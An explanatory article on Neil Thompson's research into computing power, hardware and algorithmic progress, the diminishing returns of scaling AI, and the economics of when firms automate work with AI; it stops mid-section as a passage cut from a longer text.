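# Neil Thompson on AI progress, computing power and the economy

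## Neil Thompson's work and the computing trends behind it

Neil Thompson is a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies what drives progress in computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and how that progress affects the economy. He directs MIT FutureTech, a research group he founded in 2019. His best-known argument is that AI systems have improved largely because developers put more computing power into them, and that each further step costs much more than the one before. In Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), a public interview held on 10 June, he compared this to a car industry that follows the Model T with a Lexus at three times the price, then an expensive BMW, then a Ferrari. The cars get better, but few buyers could afford to keep upgrading.

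Thompson has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science and statistics from Berkeley, plus a master's in economics from the London School of Economics, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's profile *Neil Thompson*. Before academia he worked at the chipmaker AMD, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Bain and the World Bank, among others. FutureTech has attracted more than $25 million in funding and now has over 110 researchers. Its research partners include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, which all have a stake in the questions it studies.

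The group is about half economists and half computer scientists and engineers. Thompson told the Brookings audience that the idea of combining them dates from his doctoral years, when he noticed how much a technology's future depends on its technical details. Economists who ignore those details can describe AI today but have little to say about AI in five years, while engineers who ignore the economics tend to see an amazing system and conclude that it will soon be everywhere.

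In Thompson's work, *compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. *Scaling* means improving a model by giving it more compute, parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and data. *Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. For language models, a team that included Ege Erdil and Thompson estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a set level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. The LessWrong discussion *revisiting algorithmic progress* quotes this result with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and usually among the most expensive to train.

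### Moore's law and the split in computing

Thompson came to AI through his work on computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades this gave every computer user faster machines at roughly constant prices. The trend continued because better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next round of improvement. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) cites an estimate that processor performance rose about 400,000-fold after 1971.

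The loop then weakened. Performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10% a year after 2008. Over a decade, growth of 48% a year compounds to a fiftyfold gain, while 8% a year about doubles performance. Progress slowed partly because transistors were nearing the smallest size that existing materials and designs allow. Another cause was expense. By 2017 a new chip plant cost about $7 billion, and designing a new generation of chips and starting production cost roughly as much again. Of the 25 companies that made cutting-edge chips around 2000, all but three had stopped investing enough to keep making them.

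Slower progress in ordinary processors strengthened the economic case for specialised ones. A specialised chip does fewer things than a general-purpose processor but does them much faster, provided that the work splits into many parallel, regular calculations that need little memory traffic and little numerical precision. Neural networks fit that description well. But a specialised chip has a high fixed cost, and when ordinary chips were improving by 48% a year, customers could often just wait for a faster ordinary chip. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialised design that ran 100 times faster had to sell about 83,000 units to pay off at that rate of improvement, but only 15,000 when ordinary chips improved by 8% a year. For a design only twice as fast, the threshold drops from about a million units to 81,000.

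So users leave, and each departure shrinks the market that funds better general-purpose chips, which slows their improvement further and pushes out more users. Thompson and Spanuth describe the result as a "fast lane" for applications with enough demand to justify their own hardware and a "slow lane" for everyone else, including users whose calculations are poorly suited to specialised hardware or whose demand is too small or scattered. They also projected that, if existing trends continued, the leading edge would support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as proof that the trends had to change, not as a forecast.

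Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that computers can still get faster through better software, algorithms and hardware architecture, which sit above the transistor in the stack of technologies that make up a computer. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, highlights their example of a program that multiplies two large matrices. Rewriting it from Python into C made it 47 times faster, and tuning it fully to the machine made it 62,806 times faster. Few programs can be sped up that much, and someone has to rewrite each one. The team expected such gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the steady improvement everybody used to get from miniaturisation.

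### How fast the fast lane moves

AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video graphics that are also good at the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, including Thompson, gathered data on 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, rose 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Peak speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 1.67 years. Release prices rose about 15% a year, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year.

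That is not far below the rate at which ordinary processors improved at the height of Moore's law, and at least four times their rate after 2008. AI therefore runs on chips that are still improving quickly. But the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from its main memory grew only 23% a year, so for some workloads the chip spends more and more of its time waiting for data.

NVIDIA promotes a much higher figure, a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, known as "Huang's law" after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and designers can't keep halving from four. The 2024 figure also assumes a technique for skipping zeros that doubles theoretical speed. Without these two changes, which together account for a factor of about eight,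 the gain is closer to 130-fold, or about 84% a year.

A milder version of the same objection applies to their own trend. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the study uses their 32-bit speed. Adding 16-bit support in 2016 and dedicated matrix units in 2017 then raised performance roughly tenfold. Without that gain, growth over the 18-year trend falls from 62% to something like 43% a year. The research group Epoch AI, which covers 170 devices and analyses the matrix units separately, finds 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling the two kinds of unit because they compete for the same space on the chip, and this seems right for a record of what buyers got. But extending the trend over the next decade means assuming that NVIDIA will find more gains of that size. The speeds are also theoretical peaks, and the team could not find release prices for about a third of the chips.

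Even an improvement of 41% a year is much slower than the growth in demand. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute requirements of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months, or 2.3-fold to fourfold growth a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending has to rise 1.6-fold to 2.8-fold a year to make up the difference.

### What ten times the computing power buys

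In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured computing by the number of calculations, whereas economists had usually measured it by how much firms spent on it. They collected historical data on performance and computing power in five fields, then fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the performance gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

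| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error about ⅓ °F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP, offshore) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

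Elo is a rating based on game results; a lead of 242 points corresponds to scoring about 80% against the weaker player.

The slopes are more trustworthy than the shares of improvement attributed to computing power. Computing power and performance both rose for decades, but so did much else, including the quality of the algorithms, and a regression of this kind attributes the effects of anything that rose alongside computing power to computing power itself. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their estimate implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power. Their case for causation rests on engineering practice. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one to check whether a machine twice as fast would do better. That is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish that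 computing power accounts for nine-tenths of the improvement.

In the chess regression, everything other than computing power explains only 12% of the variation. Yet the same paper cites an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Better algorithms clearly contributed a great deal. The protein and oil results are weaker still. The protein result rests on five data points, and the oil result covers the only company left of an intended four, after the team removed a time trend from its drilling record.

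What survives all this is the shape of the relationship. For forecasts three days ahead, the fitted line is

error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power in gigaflops),

where a gigaflop is a billion operations per second. A machine with a million gigaflops gives an error of about 3.0 °F, close to what NOAA achieved in 2017. To reach 2.7 °F the agency needs ten million gigaflops, for 2.4 °F a hundred million, and for 2.0 °F a billion. Each step improves the forecast by the same third of a degree, and each needs ten times the machine of the last.

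On a fixed budget, the tenfold increase in computing power takes about six years if performance per dollar grows 48% a year, and about thirty if it grows 8%. This is why the slowdown in ordinary chips worried Thompson so much. People had experienced steady progress in forecasts and much else, and that progress had depended on exponential improvement in hardware.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a fixed percentage, and it matches the weather data about as well as the straight line. Halving today's error would take roughly 35,000 times more computing power on the straight line and 300 million times more on the power law. Both would be expensive, but a planner can't tell from past data which one to use.

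### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms can reduce the amount of computing a task needs. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "algorithm families", each a set of methods for solving the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

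Better algorithms bring larger gains on larger problems. A simple sorting method needs about n² steps for n items, and a better one about n × log₂ n. The better method is 100 times faster with a thousand items and 50,000 times faster with a million. For problems of size one thousand, 18% of the algorithm families improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% for one million and 43% for one billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those three sizes.

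Improvement varied widely around these averages. Nearly half the families barely improved, some perhaps because they had already reached the mathematical optimum. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because somebody found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. Gains also came in rare jumps, unlike the smooth progress of Moore's law. Sherry and Thompson checked whether the newer methods had hidden overheads that cancelled the benefit, and found virtually none in the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the step counts.

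The study covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, so it excludes neural networks. It gives good reason to expect algorithmic progress to matter for problems with a lot of data, but it doesn't estimate how fast AI methods improve.

### Main public statements, 2020 to November 2026

- **June 2020:** *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, with Charles Leiserson and others.
- **July 2020:** *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, with Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso.
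- **February 2021:** the journal version of the article on specialised chips, Thompson and Spanuth (2021), *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*.
- **September 2021:** *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, with Yash Sherry.
- **June 2022:** *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, with Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso.
- **January 2024:** *Beyond AI Exposure*, on the cost of automating visual tasks, with Maja Svanberg and others.
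- **June 2025:** *Expertise*, on automation and wages, with David Autor.
- **July 2025:** *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, on models trained with small budgets, with Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch.
- **January 2026:** the NVIDIA study, with Emanuele Del Sozzo, Martin Fleming and Kenneth Flamm.
- **April 2026:** the "crashing waves" and "rising tides" paper on how AI capabilities spread across tasks, with Matthias Mertens and others.
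- **June 2026:** the Brookings interview, and a survey of 272 experts on AI risks with Peter Slattery and others.
- **July 2026:** *AI, Scale, and Task-Based Theories of Automation*, with Danial Lashkari, Wensu Li and Christina Qiu, a working paper listed on MIT Sloan's *Neil Thompson* page.
- **By November 2026:** comments to *WIRED* on AI in theoretical research and to *The Boston Globe* on the race between AI companies.

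## How long AI can improve by using more computing power

In July 2020 Thompson turned from chess and weather forecasts to AI itself. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers could not keep improving deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, mainly by adding computing power. Its premises were that performance has depended on computing power, that each improvement takes much more of it than the last, that chips no longer get cheaper fast enough to cover the difference, and that budgets are finite.

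The evidence came from 1,058 research papers on five applications: image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation, and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text).

### The theoretical floor

The cost of training a network grows with its number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples it learns from. Deep learning in 2020 often used more parameters than examples. The leading image classifier had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. If parameters have to grow in step with the data, compute grows with the square of the data. Statistical theory adds that error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times the data. Four times the data and four times the parameters make 16 times the compute. With performance defined as 1 divided by the error,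 this gives

compute ∝ performance⁴

as a floor. Practice may well be worse.

Thompson and colleagues attribute this heavy use of computing power to the models' flexibility, and illustrate it with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 factors matter. A model given the right ten reached a certain accuracy with 15 observations. A model that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with regularisation, a technique that favours simple answers. Regularisation reduced the data needed by much more than it reduced the computing power.

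The floor is a rough estimate. It fits the image classifiers of 2020 better than today's language models, which usually train on many more pieces of text than they have parameters.

### The ImageNet estimate

The best records came from ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Thompson and colleagues plotted each model's error against its compute, both on logarithmic scales, and found a slope of −0.11. So compute grew with about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. Compute explained 43% of the variance in performance. Only 62 of the 166 ImageNet models had enough detail for the calculation, which helps explain the wide interval.

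At the ninth power, halving the error takes 512 times (2⁹) as much compute, compared with 16 times (2⁴) at the minimum. At the ends of the interval, it takes 128 times and about 15,000 times as much.

When the team added a time trend to the regression, they found that three years of algorithmic progress was worth a tenfold increase in compute. Halving the error takes 512 times as much compute, or about 10^2.7, so better methods alone would take about eight years to do it. If speed per dollar also rises 41% a year, as it has for NVIDIA's datacenter chips, a developer on a constant budget would still halve the error in five to six years, which is slow by the standards of the 2010s.

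Developers spent more and more on computing power during the 2010s. The computing power used by the largest systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, while the move from ordinary processors to GPUs increased it only about 35-fold in total. Much of the rest came from running more chips for longer, which raises cost nearly as fast as it raises computing power. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, trained on two GPUs for five or six days. NoisyStudent, the leading classifier of 2019, trained on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips for six days.

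### What the 2020 paper concluded

Thompson and colleagues concluded that deep learning could not reach its next benchmark targets "along current trends". Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.6% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute, even on the more optimistic of their two fitted curves. They thought the cost would be prohibitive, so either researchers would find ways to improve performance with less compute or performance would stagnate. They saw some room for improvement, since the ninth power is well above the theoretical minimum.

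So the paper's claim depended on methods not becoming much more efficient. Thompson was blunter in public, telling the technology news site Synced (2020) that growth in the computing power needed "is quickly becoming unsustainable". In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a 2021 version for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the team estimated that reaching a 5% error rate would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

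### Gwern's objection and the 2022 revision

The essayist Gwern Branwen, an early advocate of scaling, objected within days that the paper ignored existing research on scaling laws, in which researchers train one design at many sizes and measure how performance changes. Thompson and colleagues had instead collected data points from unrelated papers, and the bibliography of their first version includes none of the main scaling-law papers. The omission matters because published models differ in much besides compute, including their data, their tuning and their makers' goals, so a line through all of them does not necessarily show what would happen if somebody made one of them bigger.

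Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues answered in July 2022, in an enlarged version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They argued that controlled experiments cover only the designs the experimenters chose to build, and so miss innovation across the field. They also argued that these experiments often measure scaling in the wrong direction. If a model becomes useless with slightly less compute, its performance improves enormously between the smaller size and the larger one, but this is no reason to expect further gains from making it larger still. NASNet, a family of image classifiers, seemed to need compute to grow with only the 5.3rd power of performance. Extending that trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives a predicted error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than any model had achieved.

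This is a good reply where small versions of a model perform poorly. The best evidence for the team's own slope is EfficientNet, a family of classifiers that stayed close to the best available performance at most sizes. Its exponent was 12.3, against 12.2 for the field on the same measure. But the revision covers only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so it excludes generative language models, on which developers were about to spend most of their money.

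| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet models with usable compute figures | 62 | 80 |
| Exponent linking compute to performance | 9 | 12.5 |
| 95% interval | 7 to 13.9 | 10.6 to 14.1 |
| Share of variance explained | 43% | 71% |
| Compute needed to halve the error | 512 times | about 5,800 times |
| Extra compute needed to reach 5% error | about 100,000 times | 567 times |

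The old estimate of 9 falls outside the new interval. When the team accounted separately for algorithmic progress, the exponent rose to 15.5. Based on that regression, better methods alone would take about 14 years to halve the error.

But the extra compute needed to reach a 5% error rate fell sharply. Both projections use a cruder measure of compute, the capacity of the training hardware, for which the exponent fell from about 14 to 10.8. The best error rate had also improved, from 11.6% to 9%, and the two changes contributed about equally to the drop. The estimates for other tasks were even less stable. For object detection, the exponent went from around 50 to 16. It seems fair to conclude that returns to compute were steeply diminishing, but that the projections were a poor guide to when anyone would have to stop adding compute.

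### What developers did next

Developers kept using more computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times estimates that OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is 50 million times more in eight years, or about ninefold growth a year. Much of the growth came early. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3, released shortly before the 2020 paper, is about 3 × 10²³, so growth since then has averaged a little under fourfold a year.

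The 2022 revision estimated that a 5% error on ImageNet would take about 10²⁶ operations and cost about $1 billion. This was one of the targets that the team expected would require more computing power than anyone would use. GPT-6 Astra used nearly ten times as many operations. Budgets are finite, but knowing that is of little use without an estimate of the limit, which was much higher than the paper suggested. One likely reason is that a general-purpose language model can earn money from far more customers than an image classifier.

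Performance kept improving too. It is often measured by *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Developers also found gains that pretraining loss doesn't capture. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Gains from one kind of training can't be predicted by fitting a curve to results from another.

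### The 80% claim and the three-to-seven-year forecast

In June 2026, Thompson told Brookings that about 80% of recent improvement in frontier models came from "throwing more computing power" at them. He said that continuing this trend would become unsustainably expensive within three to seven years, or roughly between 2029 and 2033.

He named no source for the 80%. The most likely one is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), in which Mertens, Thompson and co-authors analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They estimated the effect of training compute, accounting for each model's release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, developers' own techniques and shared algorithmic progress mattered much more, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold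 in efficiency.

This finding is about differences between models, whereas Thompson spoke to Brookings about improvement over time. The same factor can explain very different shares of the two. For example, if every developer adopts the same better algorithm in the same year, the algorithm explains none of the differences between that year's models, but it may explain much of the improvement since the year before.

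A rough calculation gives compute a lower share of improvement over time. It supposes that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, as the 2024 estimate by Erdil, Thompson and others suggests. Better methods are then equivalent to about 2.8 times as much compute each year. Growth in compute and better methods together raise *effective compute*, the amount adjusted for better methods, about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra compute supplies 57% of that gain, or between 45% and 70% across the estimate's confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Compute is probably still the larger contributor, but 80% looks high.

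Thompson did not define "unsustainable", and the three-to-seven-year forecast depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, the top of the range cited in the NVIDIA study, and chips keep delivering 41% more compute per dollar each year, training costs that start at $1 billion would reach about $23 billion after three years and more than $1 trillion after seven. If compute grows only 2.3-fold a year, the bottom of that range, they would reach about $4 billion after three years and $31 billion after seven, which the largest technology companies could probably afford.

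Thompson expects rising costs to change AI systems before developers run out of money to keep using more computing power. For example, he expects these costs to encourage *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gains from compute and gains from algorithms are harder to separate if some algorithms help only when compute is plentiful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Thompson and co-authors tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated from other research that the rest added a further gain of less than tenfold.

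Most of the missing improvement came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a test on small models largely misses it. With this effect included, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to give an example of an advantage that grows with compute. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might be equivalent to having 1.1 times as much compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵.

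This makes the 80% claim more defensible. If a method is worth little without a very large computer, the gain comes from the method and the computer together, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Somebody who credits all such gains to compute could reasonably arrive at 80%.

But it also undermines the 2020 calculation, which assumes that three years of better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, whatever the size of the model. If the reduction grows with scale, a new design makes the whole curve less steep. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Wilson, 2026) reports such a change. A 7.4-billion-parameter model that grew during training matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a set of language benchmarks, with about 20 times less compute, and the advantage increased with scale. These models are tiny by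 2026 standards, and the advantage may not persist at the frontier. If it does, growing models during training is the kind of "rearchitecting" that Thompson and colleagues called for in 2020.

Weather forecasting, one of Thompson's examples of steeply diminishing returns, has already changed in this way. He told Brookings that AI now makes much better forecasts possible with less computing power.

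### Why cheap models may catch up

In 2020 Thompson treated diminishing returns mainly as a threat to progress. By 2025 he also saw them as a reason leading developers might lose their advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that *meek models*, trained on a small fixed budget such as $1,000, will approach the performance of the best models even if the richest companies keep increasing their spending.

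The argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls towards a minimum that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess above that minimum by a roughly constant percentage. For illustration, suppose this cut is 30% and the frontier developer has a million times the compute of the meek one. If the meek model's excess loss is 1, the frontier model's is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, which leaves a gap of 0.88.

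Suppose that each year, better chips and algorithms quadruple the effective compute a dollar buys, which is about what the 41% and eight-month figures imply together. After ten years the meek developer has a million times more effective compute on the same budget, and its excess loss is 0.12. The frontier developer has doubled its budget every year, so its lead in compute has grown from a million times to about a billion times. But its excess loss can't fall below zero, and the gap between the two developers' losses has shrunk to 0.11.

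Models with a small gap in loss may still differ in important ways in ability. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have the same pretraining loss but differ considerably. Thompson told Brookings that on a benchmark with a maximum score, the large model reaches 90% first and the meek one follows, with a shrinking delay. But he said the larger model may keep pulling ahead where rivals compete directly and there is no maximum, as in military strategy.

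The work on scale-dependent algorithms implies that algorithmic progress has been much slower for small models than the usual estimates suggest. The illustration above, however, assumes the same fourfold annual gain for both developers. If the frontier developer benefits more from each new method, the meek developer will take longer to catch up, though it can use more of those methods as its $1,000 buys more compute.

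### Falling prices and a faster frontier

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Epoch's figures are consistent with Thompson's warning about costs, because they track the price of running a model that reaches a fixed level of performance, while he is concerned with the cost of training a better model than any that exists. What AI can already do is getting cheaper every year, but the cost of improving on it can still rise. Thompson made a similar point about fixed tasks at Brookings, where he suggested that a doctor's office might be able to transcribe its notes a year later with a model one tenth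 the size.

Recent evidence from frontier models is harder to reconcile with diminishing returns. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its successive models on its own code. The evaluator METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

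The record covers one company, one kind of text and less than a year of faster progress. A loss curve alone also can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from extra compute. If OpenAI got the improvement largely by spending more, Thompson's limit on costs may arrive early in his three-to-seven-year window. If better algorithms were responsible, the limit will arrive later and the 80% figure is out of date. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Meek models would then catch up only if those breakthroughs spread beyond the companies that made them and worked on a small budget.

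## When firms will replace human work with AI

Cheaper models let more firms afford AI, but a firm still has to find it worth using. Economists often measure *AI exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do, regardless of cost. Thompson objects that this measure can't show when, or whether, anyone will automate those tasks. He studies *cost-effective automation*, which costs the firm less in total than it saves in labour.

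His first large estimate concerned computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Svanberg, Li, Fleming, Goehring and Thompson, examined about 1,000 visual tasks in some 800 US occupations. AI could potentially do all of them. But at the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all these tasks, according to *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a 2026 Fortune article by Thompson and his FutureTech colleague Damian Saccocio.

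In simplified form, a firm should automate a task if

F ÷ T + M + c × N < w × N

where F is the cost of building the system, T the number of years it lasts, M its yearly maintenance, and N the number of times a year the firm does the task. Each time costs c with AI and w with a worker. F and M stay the same however often the firm does the task, so a large N makes automation easier to justify.

Thompson and Saccocio give the example of a bakery that could use cameras to check its ingredients for spoilage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system costs $200,000 to build, lasts five years and needs $20,000 of maintenance a year, for a total of $60,000 a year. Each baker earns $45,000 and spends 5% of the time on these checks, so the system saves $2,250 a year per baker. A corner bakery with five bakers would save $11,250 a year, almost $49,000 less than the system costs. A factory with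 100 bakers would save $225,000, which is $165,000 more than the cost. The system would break even at about 27 bakers. The corner bakery might not save even $11,250, because freeing 5% of each baker's time saves money only if the bakery can cut their hours or give them other useful work.

The 23% is a snapshot of vision systems at early prices. Costs have fallen since, so the share should now be higher.

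### Why large firms go first

In *The last mile problem in AI*, Fleming, Thompson and Li (2024) split the cost of automation into training a general model and customising it for a particular use. Many customers can share the cost of the general model, but each firm has to pay for its own customisation, the "last mile".

The last mile is longer for some tasks than for others. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the complexity of more than 420 vision tasks, based on how many separate classifications each task needs and how many categories the system has to tell apart. A zoologist's task might need one classification among 500 species, while another task might need 20 separate classifications. The paper also adjusts for the share of time that workers spend on the visual part, since a vision system doesn't replace the rest.

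*AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* (October 2026), by Lashkari, Li and colleagues including Thompson, builds these fixed costs into an economic model. The team ran an experiment on fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model to a new task) to estimate how much computing power a given accuracy requires. Using US data from 2023 and recent trends in compute prices, they project that computer vision automation will reach 23% of firms by 2035, and that those firms will account for 60% of employment. This 23% is unrelated to the earlier one. If the projection is right, the average adopter will have about five times as many employees as the average non-adopter.

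They also estimate that scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over human workers. Their March 2026 draft, *AI and Scale*, put the share at roughly three-quarters but gave the same adoption forecast. The share seems to depend a good deal on modelling choices.

As computing gets cheaper, the break-even point falls and smaller firms follow. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) finds a similar sequence in a separate model, where large users of AI first gain market share and later lose some of it to smaller adopters. Both models assume substantial fixed costs, so neither is evidence that these costs are large for every kind of AI. Some firms can also avoid fixed costs by using cloud computing, which lets them pay according to use, as shown in work by Rebekah Dix and co-authors described in MIT FutureTech's *What Model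 Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*.

### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Language models challenge the bakery argument because a firm can start using one by paying per token (a small piece of text), without building anything. Thompson and Saccocio accept that this lowers the fixed-cost barrier. The review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* concludes that AI is already lowering the minimum viable size of a business in many markets, which helps start-ups and small firms enter.

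Thompson and Saccocio place much of the remaining cost in review and reliability. A small change to the firm's rule shows why. Suppose AI produces usable work with probability p, and a worker redoes everything else from scratch. The firm then pays a for the AI, r for checking each piece of work, and (1 − p) × w for redoing the failures. This is cheaper than paying w for human work if

a + r < p × w.

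Thompson and Saccocio report that the most capable models in FutureTech's tests produced work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, a firm saves money only if the AI and the checking together cost less than two-thirds as much as the labour they replace. If the AI costs almost nothing, a firm could spend up to two hours checking a three-hour task. Plenty of office work would meet that condition. But if the only way to check a legal memo is to repeat the research, checking costs nearly as much as doing the work, and the firm saves almost nothing even when the AI is right 95% of the time.

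Undetected errors cost more. If AI adds an undetected error to 2% of tasks and each such error costs $3,000, the firm loses an average of $60 per task, half of what it would pay a worker for three hours at $40 an hour.

Firms also have to find out where they can trust AI, and this is partly a fixed cost. Testing a model on a certain kind of letter takes about the same effort whether the firm sends ten a month or ten thousand. So large firms probably keep some advantage, though a much smaller one than with custom vision systems.

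Thompson told the Brookings audience about an insurer that wanted AI to estimate car damage from customers' photographs and offer them a payment. The system couldn't match the company's human assessors, and getting it to do so would have taken a huge amount of data. Instead, the AI now fills in a form and a person corrects it, for example when the AI mistakes glare for a damaged windscreen. Thompson said this made the process eight to ten times more efficient. If that means eight to ten times less labour per claim, the insurer cut that labour by close to 90% without full automation. A person can check the form quickly by comparing it with the photograph.

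Where mistakes are especially dangerous, some companies run an older system alongside the AI and fall back on it if the two systems' results differ too much. This limits the damage, but they have to maintain both systems.

In June 2026 Thompson said that about 5% of GPT-5's answers contained mistakes, and that AI-written summaries added information that wasn't in the original 3 to 7% of the time. He also said that GPT-4 almost never multiplied ten-digit numbers correctly, though he didn't know whether anyone had repeated the test on GPT-5. These figures are a poor guide to models sold in late 2026, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. But better accuracy doesn't automatically make checking cheaper. A firm that has to read everything to find the errors pays nearly the same for review at a 1% error rate as at 5%. It saves much more when it trusts the system enough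 to check only a sample.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

How much warning workers and firms get depends on how AI improves. In a *crashing wave*, AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. In a *rising tide*, it improves steadily across most tasks at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Thompson and eight co-authors, investigates which is happening.

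They started with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 judged that a language model might save at least 10% of the time on 11,768 of the database's 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced answers. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then graded five answers to each example on a nine-point scale, without being told that AI had written them. An answer succeeded if it scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The graders also estimated how long the task would take a person.

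The first version, from spring 2026, covered just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. The July revision covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations, with a median task length of 2.75 hours. The average success rate across old and new models was 60% in both versions.

To compare short and long tasks, the team fitted an S-shaped curve:

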